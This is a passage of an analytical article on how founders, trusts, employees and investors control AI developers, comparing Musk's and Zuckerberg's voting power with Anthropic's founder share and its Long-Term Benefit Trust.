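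Stockholders who disagree with Musk will find it hard to sue. SpaceX is a Texas corporation, and its bylaws require stockholders to hold 3% of the shares before they can sue on the company's behalf. At $135 a share, that is about $53 billion, whereas Anthropic's stockholders need $2 million of stock to enforce that company's balancing duty. Plaintiffs must then prove that a director's breach of duty involved fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law, so carelessness about a dangerous model would not be enough by itself.

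Even to put a proposal to a vote, a SpaceX stockholder must canvass the holders of at least 67% of the votes on it. Everyone besides Musk holds less than 18% of the votes combined, so the stockholder has to canvass Musk too.

The charter has no time-based sunset. Class B shares convert into Class A when their owner sells them to an outsider, but not when they pass to his relatives or to trusts and companies that meet the charter's conditions. Musk's children could therefore inherit the power to choose most of an AI developer's board, but not his protection from dismissal, which applies to him by name.

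No public benefit obligation limits how he may use this power. The charter's purpose clause permits any lawful business, and xAI had dropped its public benefit status long before SpaceX bought it.

### Meta: 13% of the shares and 61% of the votes

Mark Zuckerberg's position at Meta is closer to the standard case. He owns nearly all the Class B stock, according to the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility (ICCR, 2026), an investor coalition that campaigns on social issues. That stock carries ten votes a share and gives him about 61% of the total vote. PRI's *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta (FACEBOOK, INC.)* puts his economic stake at roughly 13%. The gap between his voting and economic stakes is therefore about 48 points, wider than Musk's, although Zuckerberg holds a smaller share of the vote.

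The published counts support these figures. Meta (2026) reported that stockholders with 92.19% of the voting power took part in its annual meeting on 27 May, which puts the total voting power at about 5.62 billion votes. *Meta AGM Results*, in the newsletter corpgov, cites the company's proxy statement for Zuckerberg's 3.42 billion votes, or 60.8% of the total. The formula gives almost the same percentage for a founder who holds 13.5% of the shares at ten votes each.

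Zuckerberg's majority has limits that Musk's does not. Meta could issue about 1.2 billion more one-vote shares, a little over half as many as it has now, before his share of the vote fell to 50%. He would also reach 50% by selling about 111 million of his Class B shares, roughly a third of his holding. Selling non-voting shares would not reduce his votes, which is why some stockholders are suing over Meta's plan to issue them.

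The May results also show that if Zuckerberg voted all his shares against a proposal, unanimous support from the other stockholders would have produced only about 34% of the vote. On that assumption, the proposal about the dual-class structure, which received 26.5%, had the support of more than three-quarters of the other votes. A proposal for oversight of Meta's use of data in AI received 10.2%, which is about 30% of the other votes or slightly more.

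Zuckerberg's votes are also enough to elect directors. John Elkann kept his seat with 82.7% of the vote, but if Zuckerberg supported him, at most about half of the other votes were for Elkann. Another proposal, which received 20.1%, asked Meta to publish results for each share class separately so that investors would not have to make these estimates.

Meta has no public benefit purpose to balance this control. The *Restated Certificate of Incorporation* (2012) of Facebook, Meta's name at the time, predates Delaware's PBC law by a year, and there is no sign that Meta has converted since. Zuckerberg can use his votes to protect a costly safety decision from an investor revolt, but they do not give Meta's directors the safe harbour that a PBC's directors have.

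### Thinking Machines Lab: a majority inside the boardroom

Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer before she co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, which is reportedly a PBC. The company is private and has published no prospectus, so outsiders know its voting terms only from reporting on a $2 billion funding round in 2025. The company declined to comment on the terms.

Fortune (2025), citing the technology news site The Information, reported that Thinking Machines Lab's founding team would hold shares with 100 times the votes of standard shares. At that ratio, the team needs only about 1% of the company for a majority of the votes. But the team includes many researchers as well as Murati, so her control over stockholder votes depends on how many of those shares she holds and whether her colleagues vote with her.

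Under a more unusual term, investors led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz were to accept that Murati's board vote would equal those of all the other directors combined, plus one, according to Palazzolo and Mascarenhas in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal*. With four other directors, she would have five of nine votes. If investors negotiated two more seats, she would have seven of 13. Because she gains a vote with each added director, enlarging the board cannot give the others a majority.

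Supervoting stock mainly gives a founder control over who sits on the board. The directors then make the company's decisions, and each of them, including the founder, normally has one vote. At Meta, the other directors could outvote Zuckerberg on whether to release a model, and their decision would stand until he replaced them or they gave way. They would probably give way, because they know he can replace them. But he would have to argue with them first, and removing several directors over a safety dispute would be public.

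A weighted board vote skips that step. Murati can decide the release at the same meeting, even if every other director objects. Palazzolo, in *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage*, describes her power as essentially a full veto over decisions such as accepting an acquisition offer or firing executives. Because her vote outweighs all the others combined, she can also pass a proposal that no other director supports.

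One investor told Fortune that such terms are quite rare and unlikely to spread, because they prevent the board from doing its core job of checking major corporate decisions. If one founder wins every vote, he argued, the other directors effectively lose their say in matters such as when to sell the company. They cannot stop her, but they can still ask questions, inspect documents and record their dissent in the minutes, which may restrain a founder who worries about a lawsuit.

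A weighted board vote makes it clearer who is responsible for a decision. A founder who controls a company only through stock can blame the board for a bad decision, but Murati would cast the deciding vote as a director, with a director's duties. If she had a personal interest in the decision, such as a job with the company offering to buy hers, a court would probably closely examine a board vote that passed only because of her.

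Murati's weighted vote also depends on her holding a board seat, which is an elected position. Unless the company's documents protect her seat, stockholders with enough votes could remove her from the board, and she would lose the weighted vote. Her seat may therefore depend on the founding team's 100-vote shares. In January 2026, Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that several key Thinking Machines Lab employees had returned to OpenAI within a week.

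### When the founder's judgment is the only safeguard

In the earlier example of a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, investors cannot easily force its release if Musk, Zuckerberg or Murati wants to hold it back for six months. Musk is the most secure, because nobody can dismiss him and very few stockholders could sue. Zuckerberg can win any general stockholder vote. Murati can win the board vote, and if her company is a PBC, its directors also have the safe harbour that Meta's directors lack.

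Suppose the founder wants to release the model and every other director wants to wait. Musk has one vote on SpaceX's board of eight, so the others could pass a resolution to delay. He could then sign a written consent removing the four other Class B directors. As the only Class B director left, he could fill their seats and win the next vote. Zuckerberg could also replace directors who resisted him, while Murati could prevail without replacing any.

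None of the reported voting terms requires the founder to test a model, consult a safety team or explain a release to anyone. If a founder's concern about safety is sincere and strong, freedom from investors is valuable. But that concern is one person's, and it can change without a charter amendment or a stockholder vote.

Founders with voting control still depend on their employees. A founder who overrules the safety team may lose researchers whom the company cannot replace, as the departures from Thinking Machines Lab suggest, but competitors can likewise threaten to hire researchers away from a founder who delays. Supervoting shares also give a founder no power to waive the law. SpaceX told investors that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act may impose requirements on developers of large AI models, including safety measures and incident reports. Musk can choose the directors who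 must comply with those laws.

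## The single share that gives Anthropic's founders 50.1% of the votes

Anthropic's seven founders hold 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters through a single Class F share. The share has no economic rights, so it earns no dividends and would receive nothing if the company were sold. It belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are the founders and whose purpose is to let them vote the share together. Musk and Zuckerberg, by contrast, each hold a majority of the votes through a large block of stock that they could sell.

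### From a press report to the listing

On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. That draft contained no founder share. On 18 August, *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported that the company was preparing stock with extra votes to insulate its founders from shareholder pressure. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Few founders in recent decades have led a company to its IPO with so small a stake.

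The 50.1% figure became public on 24 September. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), Anthropic was then asking its existing shareholders to approve a plan that copied a founder-control structure at Palantir, a data-analysis company. Investors who bought in the public offering had no vote on the plan.

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October and chose the ticker ANT. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a group of more than 20 banks, as Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported. In November the company offered 801.3 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, and existing holders offered another 23.6 million, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Those holders were evidently the seven founders, since each planned to sell 3,378,378 shares, or about 23.6 million in total.

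The final price of $83 was above the range. At that price, each founder's sale was worth about $280 million, and the new shares would have raised about $66.5 billion, assuming their number did not change. Alphabet and six other technology companies had agreed to buy a further $26 billion of stock privately. Trading began on 19 November. Anthropic had arranged to issue the Class F share immediately before the offering, so the founders had a majority of the votes from the first trade.

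### Four of the seven founders decide

The members of Founder LLC all work at Anthropic:

- Dario Amodei, chief executive;
- Daniela Amodei, his sister, president and chair of the board;
- Tom Brown, chief compute officer;
- Jack Clark, head of the Anthropic Institute, a research arm of the company;
- Jared Kaplan, chief science officer;
- Sam McCandlish, chief architect;
- Christopher Olah, head of interpretability research, which studies what happens inside AI models.

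Benjamin Mann is not a member of Founder LLC and has no part in its 50.1% of the votes, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* pointed out. He has worked at Anthropic since January 2021, and the company acknowledges in its prospectus that he is "often referred to as a co-founder".

Each member has one vote on how to use the share, regardless of how much Anthropic stock they own. A majority decides, so four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1%. The other three founders may vote their own ordinary shares the other way, but they cannot change the outcome, even if every other stockholder joins them.

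Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that four founders are enough to decide any ordinary issue. Some decisions inside Founder LLC need more than a simple majority, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which does not list them. A higher threshold gives a minority of founders a veto. If a decision needed five votes, for example, any three founders could block it.

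If the founders don't reach a majority, the Class F share generally votes in the same proportions as the ordinary shares, provided there is a quorum. Suppose one founder abstains and the other six split 3–3 over a merger, while holders of ordinary shares vote 70% in favour. The Class F share then also votes 70% in favour, so the merger gets 70% of the total and the holders of ordinary shares in effect decide the matter. The founders hold ordinary shares too, but if the six have similar holdings, their votes would roughly cancel out, leaving the choice to outside investors.

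Seven members vote yes or no, so a tie can happen only if somebody abstains or is absent. A founder who cannot accept either side's position can therefore leave the decision to the market by not voting. The deal lawyer writing in The Legal 500 admitted that they would not have thought of giving the public the tie-break, and expected firms that advise shareholders on their votes to ask about it first.

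The need for four votes is the main difference from SpaceX, where Musk needs nobody's agreement. Dario Amodei cannot carry a stockholder vote alone, and even with his sister's support he needs two more founders. The strength of this check depends on how often the founders disagree. They left OpenAI together in 2020 and, as The Straits Times noted, have stayed united since, which suggests that 4–3 votes will be rare. Nobody has yet seen how the group behaves when it is badly divided.

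### What the share votes on

The Class F share carries votes on matters that go to stockholders as a whole, including stockholder proposals, mergers that need stockholder approval, and the election of directors whom the Long-Term Benefit Trust does not choose. The trust elects and removes a majority of the board through its own Class T share, and the founders' 50.1% does not count in those elections. The Legal 500 therefore slightly overstates the founder share's reach when it describes the share as voting on everything put to stockholders.

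Delaware law also gives each class of shares a separate vote on a charter amendment that would worsen its rights. For instance, to halve the dividends due on ordinary shares alone, the founders would need the consent of that class as well as their own majority.

Stockholders do not vote on product decisions, so Founder LLC could not order the release or delay of the hacking model in the earlier example. Its members could influence the decision through their jobs, and some of them as directors. The Class F share would matter if investors objected to a delay and proposed a resolution calling for the model's release, or tried to vote out the directors they help elect. Four founders could defeat either attempt.

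### A majority that new shares cannot dilute

Ordinary supervoting stock leaves founders open to dilution because it fixes the number of votes per share. Anthropic's charter instead fixes the percentage and lets the number of votes change. If the ordinary shares have A votes in total, the Class F share has F votes, where:

F / (F + A) = 0.501

F = (0.501 / 0.499) × A ≈ 1.004 × A

Libnanews reports that the charter resets the single share's voting weight for each vote, on the date that determines who may take part. The share therefore always has slightly more votes than all the ordinary shares together.

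The vote counts can be estimated from the final prospectus. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* puts each founder's holding after the offering at about 238 million to 242 million ordinary shares, or 3.2% of the class. That implies a class of about 7.5 billion shares, so the Class F share would carry about 7.53 billion votes, roughly 30 million more than all the other shares combined.

In practice the margin will be wider, because many small investors don't vote. If the holders of 80% of the ordinary shares voted, the Class F share would carry about 56% of the votes cast.

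The founders also vote their own ordinary shares. If these make up a fraction g of the class, the founders' combined vote is:

50.1% + 49.9% × g

Seven holdings of 3.2% each make g about 22.4%, which adds 11.2 percentage points and brings the founders' total to 61.3% of the votes. Leaving out the stock options and unvested shares included in these holdings lowers the total by only about 0.1 points. Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*, a Russian news report, put the founders' votes at 51.1%. That figure cannot be right if they own 22% of the ordinary shares, as the same report states.

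The table compares this arrangement with a hypothetical one that has no Class F share. In the hypothetical arrangement, each share the founders own carries ten votes, but only one vote if they sell it or give it away.

| Situation | Founders' fraction of the ordinary shares | Their votes with the Class F share | Their votes with ten-vote shares instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the listing | 22.4% | 61.3% | 74% |
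| Anthropic doubles the number of ordinary shares | 11.2% | 55.7% | 56% |
| The founders give away 80% of their shares | 4.5% | 52.3% | 32% |
| The founders keep only 2% of their shares | 0.4% | 50.3% | 4% |

Ten-vote shares would have given the founders more power on the day of the listing. But the founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and with ten-vote shares they would lose their majority by doing so. The Class F share lets them give that wealth away and keep control. It also removes a check that ordinary supervoting stock places on founders. Zuckerberg, for example, has to keep a large part of his fortune in Meta to keep his majority there.

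The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their share of the votes. Mint reports that 846.8 million shares amount to just under 5% of Anthropic on a fully diluted basis, which counts options and convertible debt as shares. The total on that basis is therefore at least 17 billion shares, and the founders own 9% to 10% of them. Any four founders can direct the Class F share, and together those four own less than 6%.

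The founders' wedge is thus a little over 50 points, close to Meta's 48. If they each kept only 2% of their shares, the wedge would still be about 50 points, but they would bear far less of the cost of their decisions. A six-month delay that took $10 billion off the company's value would cost the seven founders nearly $1 billion in total with their current holdings, but about $20 million with the reduced ones.

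### Why Amazon and Google hold shares without votes

The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Anthropic also has Class N shares, which have the same claim on its profits but no vote unless the law requires one. After the listing, Amazon was due to own about 14.7% of the company and Alphabet, Google's parent, about 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's reading of the prospectus. Amazon has 1.92 billion Class N shares. It owns far more of the company than any founder does, but it has no vote in ordinary elections, no board seat and no right to send an observer, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO*.

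Google and Amazon both sell Anthropic computing power and also compete with it. If they held voting shares, Google could help elect the directors of a company whose models compete with Gemini, and Amazon could do the same at a company that has promised to spend at least $110 billion on its cloud services. Class N shares let them invest without that vote. This probably also helps them argue to competition authorities that they do not control Anthropic.

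Amazon, Google and Microsoft can still put pressure on Anthropic without relying on votes, because they are suppliers that also bring it customers. In the first half of 2026, 48% of Anthropic's revenue came through its relationships with their cloud businesses.

Anthropic's own public benefit fund also holds Class N shares, which, according to thezvi, keeps the fund from voting. If the fund could vote, Anthropic's management might gain influence over elections through stock the company had set aside for public purposes.

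Sostav's *Amazon и Google получат почти 30% Anthropic после IPO* reports that the Class N shares Amazon is receiving can convert into voting Class A shares when sold. If Amazon sold all 1.92 billion to the public, Class A votes would rise from about 7.5 billion to 9.4 billion. The Class F share's votes would increase proportionally, keeping it at 50.1% of the total, but the founders' combined vote would fall from 61.3% to about 59%.

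### The company's reason and its warnings

Anthropic justifies the arrangement in its prospectus by describing the seven founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This claim rests on who the founders are, and it would be easier to assess if they had accepted specific duties in return for the votes, such as a promise to oppose any sale to a buyer who would abandon safety testing. The balancing duty covers directors' management of the company but not stockholders' votes, so a founder can vote the share without weighing the public benefit unless Founder LLC's own rules require otherwise.

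In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A shares that they cannot change the outcome of a stockholder vote or director election "regardless of how they vote", as Protos reported. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, which relays CNBC's reporting, adds that the structure could make it harder to complete an unwanted merger, buy the company by offering to purchase shares directly from their holders, or remove directors by a stockholder vote. It also lists a warning that the interests of the founders, Founder LLC and the trust may differ from those of other shareholders.

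The justification for the Class F share and the warnings about it concern the same power. The founders could use the share to protect the company's mission by refusing a government-backed buyer that offered twice the market price but wanted Anthropic's models for surveillance. They could also refuse a buyer that offered the same price and promised stronger safeguards but planned to replace the founders, because the reported terms don't distinguish between the two cases.

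Anthropic also says its structure has no direct precedent among public companies. That is consistent with the report that it copied Palantir, since Palantir has no trust that elects most of its directors. Investors have seen how founders have used ten-vote shares at Meta for 14 years, but they have no comparable record for a group of founders who share one vote and choose only a minority of the board.

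### When the share expires

The Class F share has no time-based sunset. It lasts as long as enough founders remain eligible to vote it, and the eligibility conditions are easy to meet. According to Mint, a founder may sell or give away up to 98% of the stock they held at the listing and keep their vote in Founder LLC. The remaining 2% is about 4.8 million shares, worth roughly $400 million at the offer price. A founder who fulfilled the pledge to give away 80% would still have ten times the minimum.

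The sunset begins when fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. After a 450-day transition period, Anthropic redeems the share without payment. If the number of eligible founders fell to two on 1 January 2030 and stayed there, the 90 days would run to the end of March, and the founders' special vote would end in late June 2031. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end the arrangement.

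Suppose four founders leave Anthropic, sell all their shares and lose their votes in Founder LLC, while the other three stay. The sunset does not begin, because three remaining founders are enough to prevent it. The Class F share still carries 50.1% of the votes, but two people can direct it instead of four. Together with their own Class A shares, it would give them about 53% of all the votes, while they would own less than 3% of the company on a fully diluted basis.

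The departures therefore concentrate power in the founders who remain. Anthropic's argument for trusting a group weakens as the group shrinks, but the group's share of the vote stays the same until only two members are left. If Dario and Daniela Amodei were among the last three, the siblings could direct the majority vote over the third founder's objection, whereas they need two allies in a group of seven and one in a group of four.

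If one of the three then also left, the 90-day period would start. The two remaining founders would have to agree on how to vote the Class F share; otherwise it would follow the Class A vote. They would presumably keep this power through the transition, since Anthropic redeems the share only at the end. A chief executive who wanted to hold back a dangerous model, or to sell the company first, would thus have well over a year's notice before investors gained the votes.

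It is less clear what happens when founders resign but keep their stock. The press accounts describe a test based on shareholding, and Business Standard reported in September that the plan would apply as long as three founders retained a minimum number of shares. If employment doesn't matter, four founders could quit over a safety dispute, join a competitor, and still outvote the three who stayed. Requiring founders to remain employed would prevent that, but it would also let whoever can fire a founder remove a vote from Founder LLC.

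Few people expect the share to expire soon. The founders are still in their posts and together hold hundreds of times the stock that one of them needs to remain eligible. Thezvi expects the share to expire well after Anthropic anticipates the singularity, the point at which AI improves so fast that people can no longer predict or direct events. If so, the founders will keep their majority throughout the period when the company believes its decisions matter most.

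Once the share is gone, Class A holders will decide general stockholder matters with one vote per share, and the employees' special Class E shares, which vote only on certain matters, will expire too. KSL reports that Anthropic's board will then divide into three groups of similar size, each serving a three-year term. On a board of seven, two or three seats would come up for election each year, so investors would still be unable to replace the board quickly.

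A staggered board of this kind, once a popular defence against hostile takeovers, would replace part of the protection that the founders' votes had provided. Stockholders can normally remove directors on a staggered board early only for cause, so a buyer who acquired most of the Class A shares the day after the redemption might need three annual elections to fill every seat that stockholders elect.

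Even then, the buyer would have only a minority of the board, because the trust's right to elect the majority does not depend on the founders' share and would continue without it. Anthropic would probably also remain a controlled company under Nasdaq's rules, since KSL and UA.News both attribute that status to the trust's power over the board. The Legal 500's lawyer instead linked it to the timing of the Class F share. Anthropic already uses the exemption that comes with this status to seat Daniela Amodei, an executive and therefore not independent, on the board's nominating committee.

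## The trust that elects most of Anthropic's directors

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and can remove them, Stokel-Walker reports. The founders' special share controls the election of the other three. The trust's four directors can outvote the rest of the board if they agree, so the trust has more power over who runs Anthropic than Amazon, Google and the public stockholders combined. But on thezvi's reading of the prospectus, the founders can overrule the trust if enough employees side with them.

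### A trust with a purpose instead of beneficiaries

Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes a description of Anthropic's trust as a purpose trust "under the common law of Delaware", with the same purpose as the company. A purpose trust has a goal instead of beneficiaries. In an ordinary trust, a trustee manages property for particular people, who can go to court if the trustee neglects them. Anthropic's trust pursues its purpose through the Class T share, which carries no claim on profits and generally carries a vote only on the trust's own board seats.

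The trust has no beneficiaries who could sue to enforce it, so the trust agreement has to give that power to somebody else. John Morley and colleagues, who drafted the design as Anthropic's outside counsel, explain in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the agreement can be enforced by the company and by groups of stockholders who have held enough of its equity for long enough. Neither represents the public that the trust is meant to serve, and both might make more money if the trustees stopped paying attention to the risks of AI.

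Like the directors, the trustees must use their powers so that the company combines the pursuit of profit with its mission. The trust is therefore a poor way to make Anthropic stop selling AI altogether. Trustees who elected directors for that purpose would invite a claim that they had neglected their duty to consider profit.

### From one seat in five to four in seven

Anthropic set up the trust in 2023. According to Morley and colleagues, the founders believed that AI might soon become immensely powerful, while the companies developing it still faced few limits. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body whose power to elect directors would grow in stages until it could elect a majority of the board. The stages depended on time and on how much money the company raised, but the trust was to have its majority within four years regardless.

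In November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, Anthropic's trust elected one of the company's five directors. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap, for its article *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that the trust would eventually elect three. The board has since grown to seven, so a majority is now four. *The Trust*, an anonymous essay, dates the trust's fourth appointment to 14 April 2026, about six months before Anthropic published its prospectus.

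Phasing in the trust's role gave Anthropic time to correct a new design before the company depended on it. It also left the trust with little power while the company raised its first tens of billions of dollars and chose the investors and suppliers it now relies on.

Five of the current directors are:

- Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, who chairs the board;
- Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix and the lead independent director;
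- Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis;
- Chris Liddell, a White House official in the first Trump administration;
- Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent.

Dario Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, an investor at the venture capital firm Spark Capital, were directors in 2023. If both have kept their seats, the board has seven members. *The Trust* names Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan as directors whom the trust elected, but it counts Narasimhan as the fourth, so one is unnamed. That director is most likely Liddell, since the others are two founders and an investor who joined before the trust had any seats.

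Narasimhan and Liddell also make up the board's safety and risk committee, according to KSL. If Liddell holds a Class T seat, the trust elects and can remove both members of the committee most directly concerned with dangerous models.

### How trustees get and keep their posts

The trust has room for five trustees. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity. Another trustee, Richard Fontaine, heads the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined in July 2026. In October, Anthropic announced that Christopher Stubbs, an experimental physicist and former dean of science at Harvard, had joined, CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported. UA.News' *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust* reported that he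 filled one of two vacancies, so one seat is still empty.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Since then the trustees have elected their own successors, and each term lasts one year. Stockholders and outside representatives of the public take no part in these elections. The short term makes it easy for the trustees to part with a colleague by not re-electing her, but it also means that each trustee needs the others' support every year to stay.

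Anthropic calls the trustees "financially disinterested", and *The Trust* says that they own no equity and draw no salary. A trustee with Anthropic stock would lose money whenever the directors she had elected delayed a profitable model, so the bar on equity removes the most obvious temptation to put profit first. But it also removes the most obvious reward for doing the job well, since a trustee who reads safety reports carefully earns no more than one who skims them.

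### What it would take to dismiss the chief executive

In the earlier example of a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, suppose Dario Amodei wants to release it immediately and the trustees think he should no longer run the company. The trust cannot dismiss him, so the trustees would have to work through the four Class T directors. NDTV Profit describes the trust's authority under the prospectus as operating through the board's membership, and Libnanews says the trust appoints and advises but does not run the business or set its strategy.

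The trustees could begin by telling the directors elected by the trust about their concerns. These directors may listen carefully, since the trust can remove them, but they don't have to obey, because each has her own balancing duty. A director who dismissed the chief executive merely because a trustee had asked her to would have trouble claiming that her decision was informed.

If the directors refused, the trust could remove some or all of them and elect replacements. It owns all the Class T stock, so it would not need any other stockholder's support. The new directors would then have to study the dispute, call a board meeting and vote. Under Delaware's default rule, a majority of the directors is a quorum, and a majority of those present decides. The table assumes that all seven seats are filled, that Dario Amodei holds one of them, and that the three directors the trust did not elect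 support him.

| Situation | For dismissal | Against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four Class T directors agree | 4 | 3 | He loses his job |
| One Class T director refuses | 3 | 4 | He stays |
| One Class T director refuses, and he does not vote on his own case | 3 | 3 | He stays, because a tie fails |
| All four agree, but the decision needs five votes | 4 | 3 | He stays |

The trust thus has a majority of only one seat, and its control may be weaker than that suggests. thezvi calls one of the four seats "trickier" than the others. International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* quotes the prospectus as saying that the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove the Class T directors", and "generally" leaves room for an exception. If anyone else can block the trust's choice for even one seat, the trustees can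 rely on only three of the seven votes, and to prevail they would have to win over a director they did not freely choose.

A supermajority rule would have a similar effect. Delaware law lets a company's charter or bylaws require more than a simple majority for particular board decisions, and the trust's four directors could not make a decision that needed five votes on their own. NDTV Profit's account of the prospectus mentions no such rule for dismissing the chief executive. A five-vote rule would also protect the trust, because the three other directors would need two defectors from Class T to act, rather than one.

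Anthropic used to deny that the trust could dismiss its chief executive. TIME reported that during the OpenAI crisis, worried investors and clients asked Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he said it couldn't. A spokesperson was more specific, telling TheWrap that the trust could not dismiss the chief executive, the president or any other employee, even after it elected most of the board.

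The spokesperson's statement remains correct, but it is less reassuring to investors now than when the trust elected one director. OpenAI's nonprofit directors dismissed Altman themselves, whereas Anthropic's trustees would need directors who agreed with them. That extra step would slow a dismissal and give someone who is neither a trustee nor an executive a chance to object, but a dismissal would still be possible. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto who talked to Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could imagine a similar crisis there.

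Even if Amodei were dismissed, he might keep his vote in Founder LLC, and he and his co-founders could then try to take away the trust's power.

### The investors' old power to end the trust

As the only holder of Class T stock, the trust could use its class vote to veto an ordinary charter amendment that took away its right to fill board seats. A power to overrule the trustees must therefore be written in advance, into either the terms of the share or the trust agreement. For instance, a charter could end the share's rights or transfer the share to someone else once a specified group of stockholders had voted for it.

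The 2023 design included such an override. Anthropic expected the trustees to agree to most changes, along with the board or the other stockholders, but a "failsafe" allowed changes without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority of stockholders wanted them. The required supermajority was to rise as the trust gained seats, because by then the company would have more experience with the arrangement and more would depend on it.

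Anthropic did not at first publish the size of that supermajority. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the trust on unclear terms, and argued that Anthropic had therefore not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. Knowing the percentage would not have settled the question. Only some investors held voting stock, so an outsider could not tell whether a supermajority would take two large funds or 50 small ones. The essay's author later saw more of the company's documents and tentatively concluded that the threshold was reasonable.

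On 1 June 2026, the day Anthropic announced its confidential filing, Fortune (2026) reported that a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust. The scholars Fried and Reiter think such a "kill switch" is sensible, because guardians who answer to nobody can harm both investors and the mission (*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, EIN Presswire).

The investors who could end the trust were also the people whose pressure it was supposed to resist. If the trust's directors had held back a model for two years and this had halved Anthropic's value, the investors would have had a motive to end the trust, and enough votes if nearly all of them agreed. The supermajority requirement protected the trust against a few impatient funds, but much less against a decision costly enough to unite the investors.

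### Founders and employees as the new override

thezvi reads the 2026 terms as putting founders and employees in the investors' place. Employees other than the co-founders take part through Class E shares, which carry no claim on profits and let them vote only on a narrow set of matters. An employee's number of votes depends almost entirely on how many of her Anthropic shares she has pledged to charity. Stokel-Walker likewise reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement from several parties, so four founders who control the Class F share should not be able to end the trust by themselves.

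The threshold and numbers in this example are invented. Suppose overruling the trust requires the Class F share plus two-thirds of the Class E votes, and each pledged share gives an employee one vote. Fifty early employees have pledged 4 million shares each, and 5,000 later recruits have pledged 20,000 each. The early employees then have 200 million votes and the recruits have 100 million.

The founders and all 50 early employees can together overrule the trust with exactly the two-thirds required, even if all 5,000 recruits, the trustees and every public investor object. If one of the 50 withdraws her support, the motion has 196 million votes, or 65.3%, and needs support from 200 of the recruits to pass. If the founders are divided and the Class F share does not support the motion, it fails no matter how the employees vote.

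Raising the threshold would give the recruits more influence. At three-quarters, the motion would need 225 million votes, so even if all 50 early employees supported it, a quarter of the recruits would have to join them. At 90%, any eight of the early employees could block it. The balance of power between the trust and the founders therefore depends on the percentage in the charter and on how widely employees have spread their pledges.

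Pressure from employees with valuable equity helped force OpenAI's directors to take Altman back, and Anthropic has given its own employees a formal vote. But Anthropic weights those votes by charitable pledges. This is useful because the employees with the most Class E votes have promised to give away much of their stock, so a fall in the share price would cost them less personally than it would cost a colleague who planned to keep everything.

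Pledges do not make these employees neutral. Their charities would receive less money if the stock fell, and an employee who hopes to fund malaria treatment or AI safety research may care a great deal about that. She may also trust Dario Amodei's judgment after working for him for years. The override gives the final say to people who know the company's models better than the trustees do, and whose friendships, careers and plans depend on the company.

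Overruling the trust could also increase the founders' power. If the Class T share lost its rights and all stockholders elected the whole board, the founders, with their 50.1%, would decide seven seats instead of three. That prospect would give them a reason to end the trust regardless of how the trustees had behaved. The employees are the main safeguard against this, which is another reason the Class E threshold matters.

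The trust's position becomes stronger when the Class F share expires, because the Class E shares expire too and the founders and employees can no longer use their shares together to overrule the trust. The Class T share can continue, with its own conditions for amendment. Thezvi therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders are gone. Until then, the trustees have to consider before any confrontation whether the founders and employees would reverse the result.

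Anthropic says the prospectus's provisions for the loss or transfer of the Class T stock are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", KSL reports. Flexibility is a reasonable aim for an arrangement without a direct precedent. But a serious dispute over safety is one of the times when someone would most want to change the trust, and it is when the trustees would most need to know that their decision would stand.

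### Why Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a controlled company

UA.News reports that Anthropic is a controlled company because its trust can elect four of the seven directors, although the trust has one share and no stake in the profits. SpaceX has the same status because of Musk's large block of stock.

A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors, and it need not put independent directors in charge of executive pay or the choice of board candidates, on the theory that the controlling holder can look after its own interests. The company must still have an independent audit committee. Anthropic says it uses only one of these exemptions. Most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and compensation committees, according to Financial Express. Its nominating and corporate governance committee is not fully independent because Daniela Amodei has a seat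 on it.

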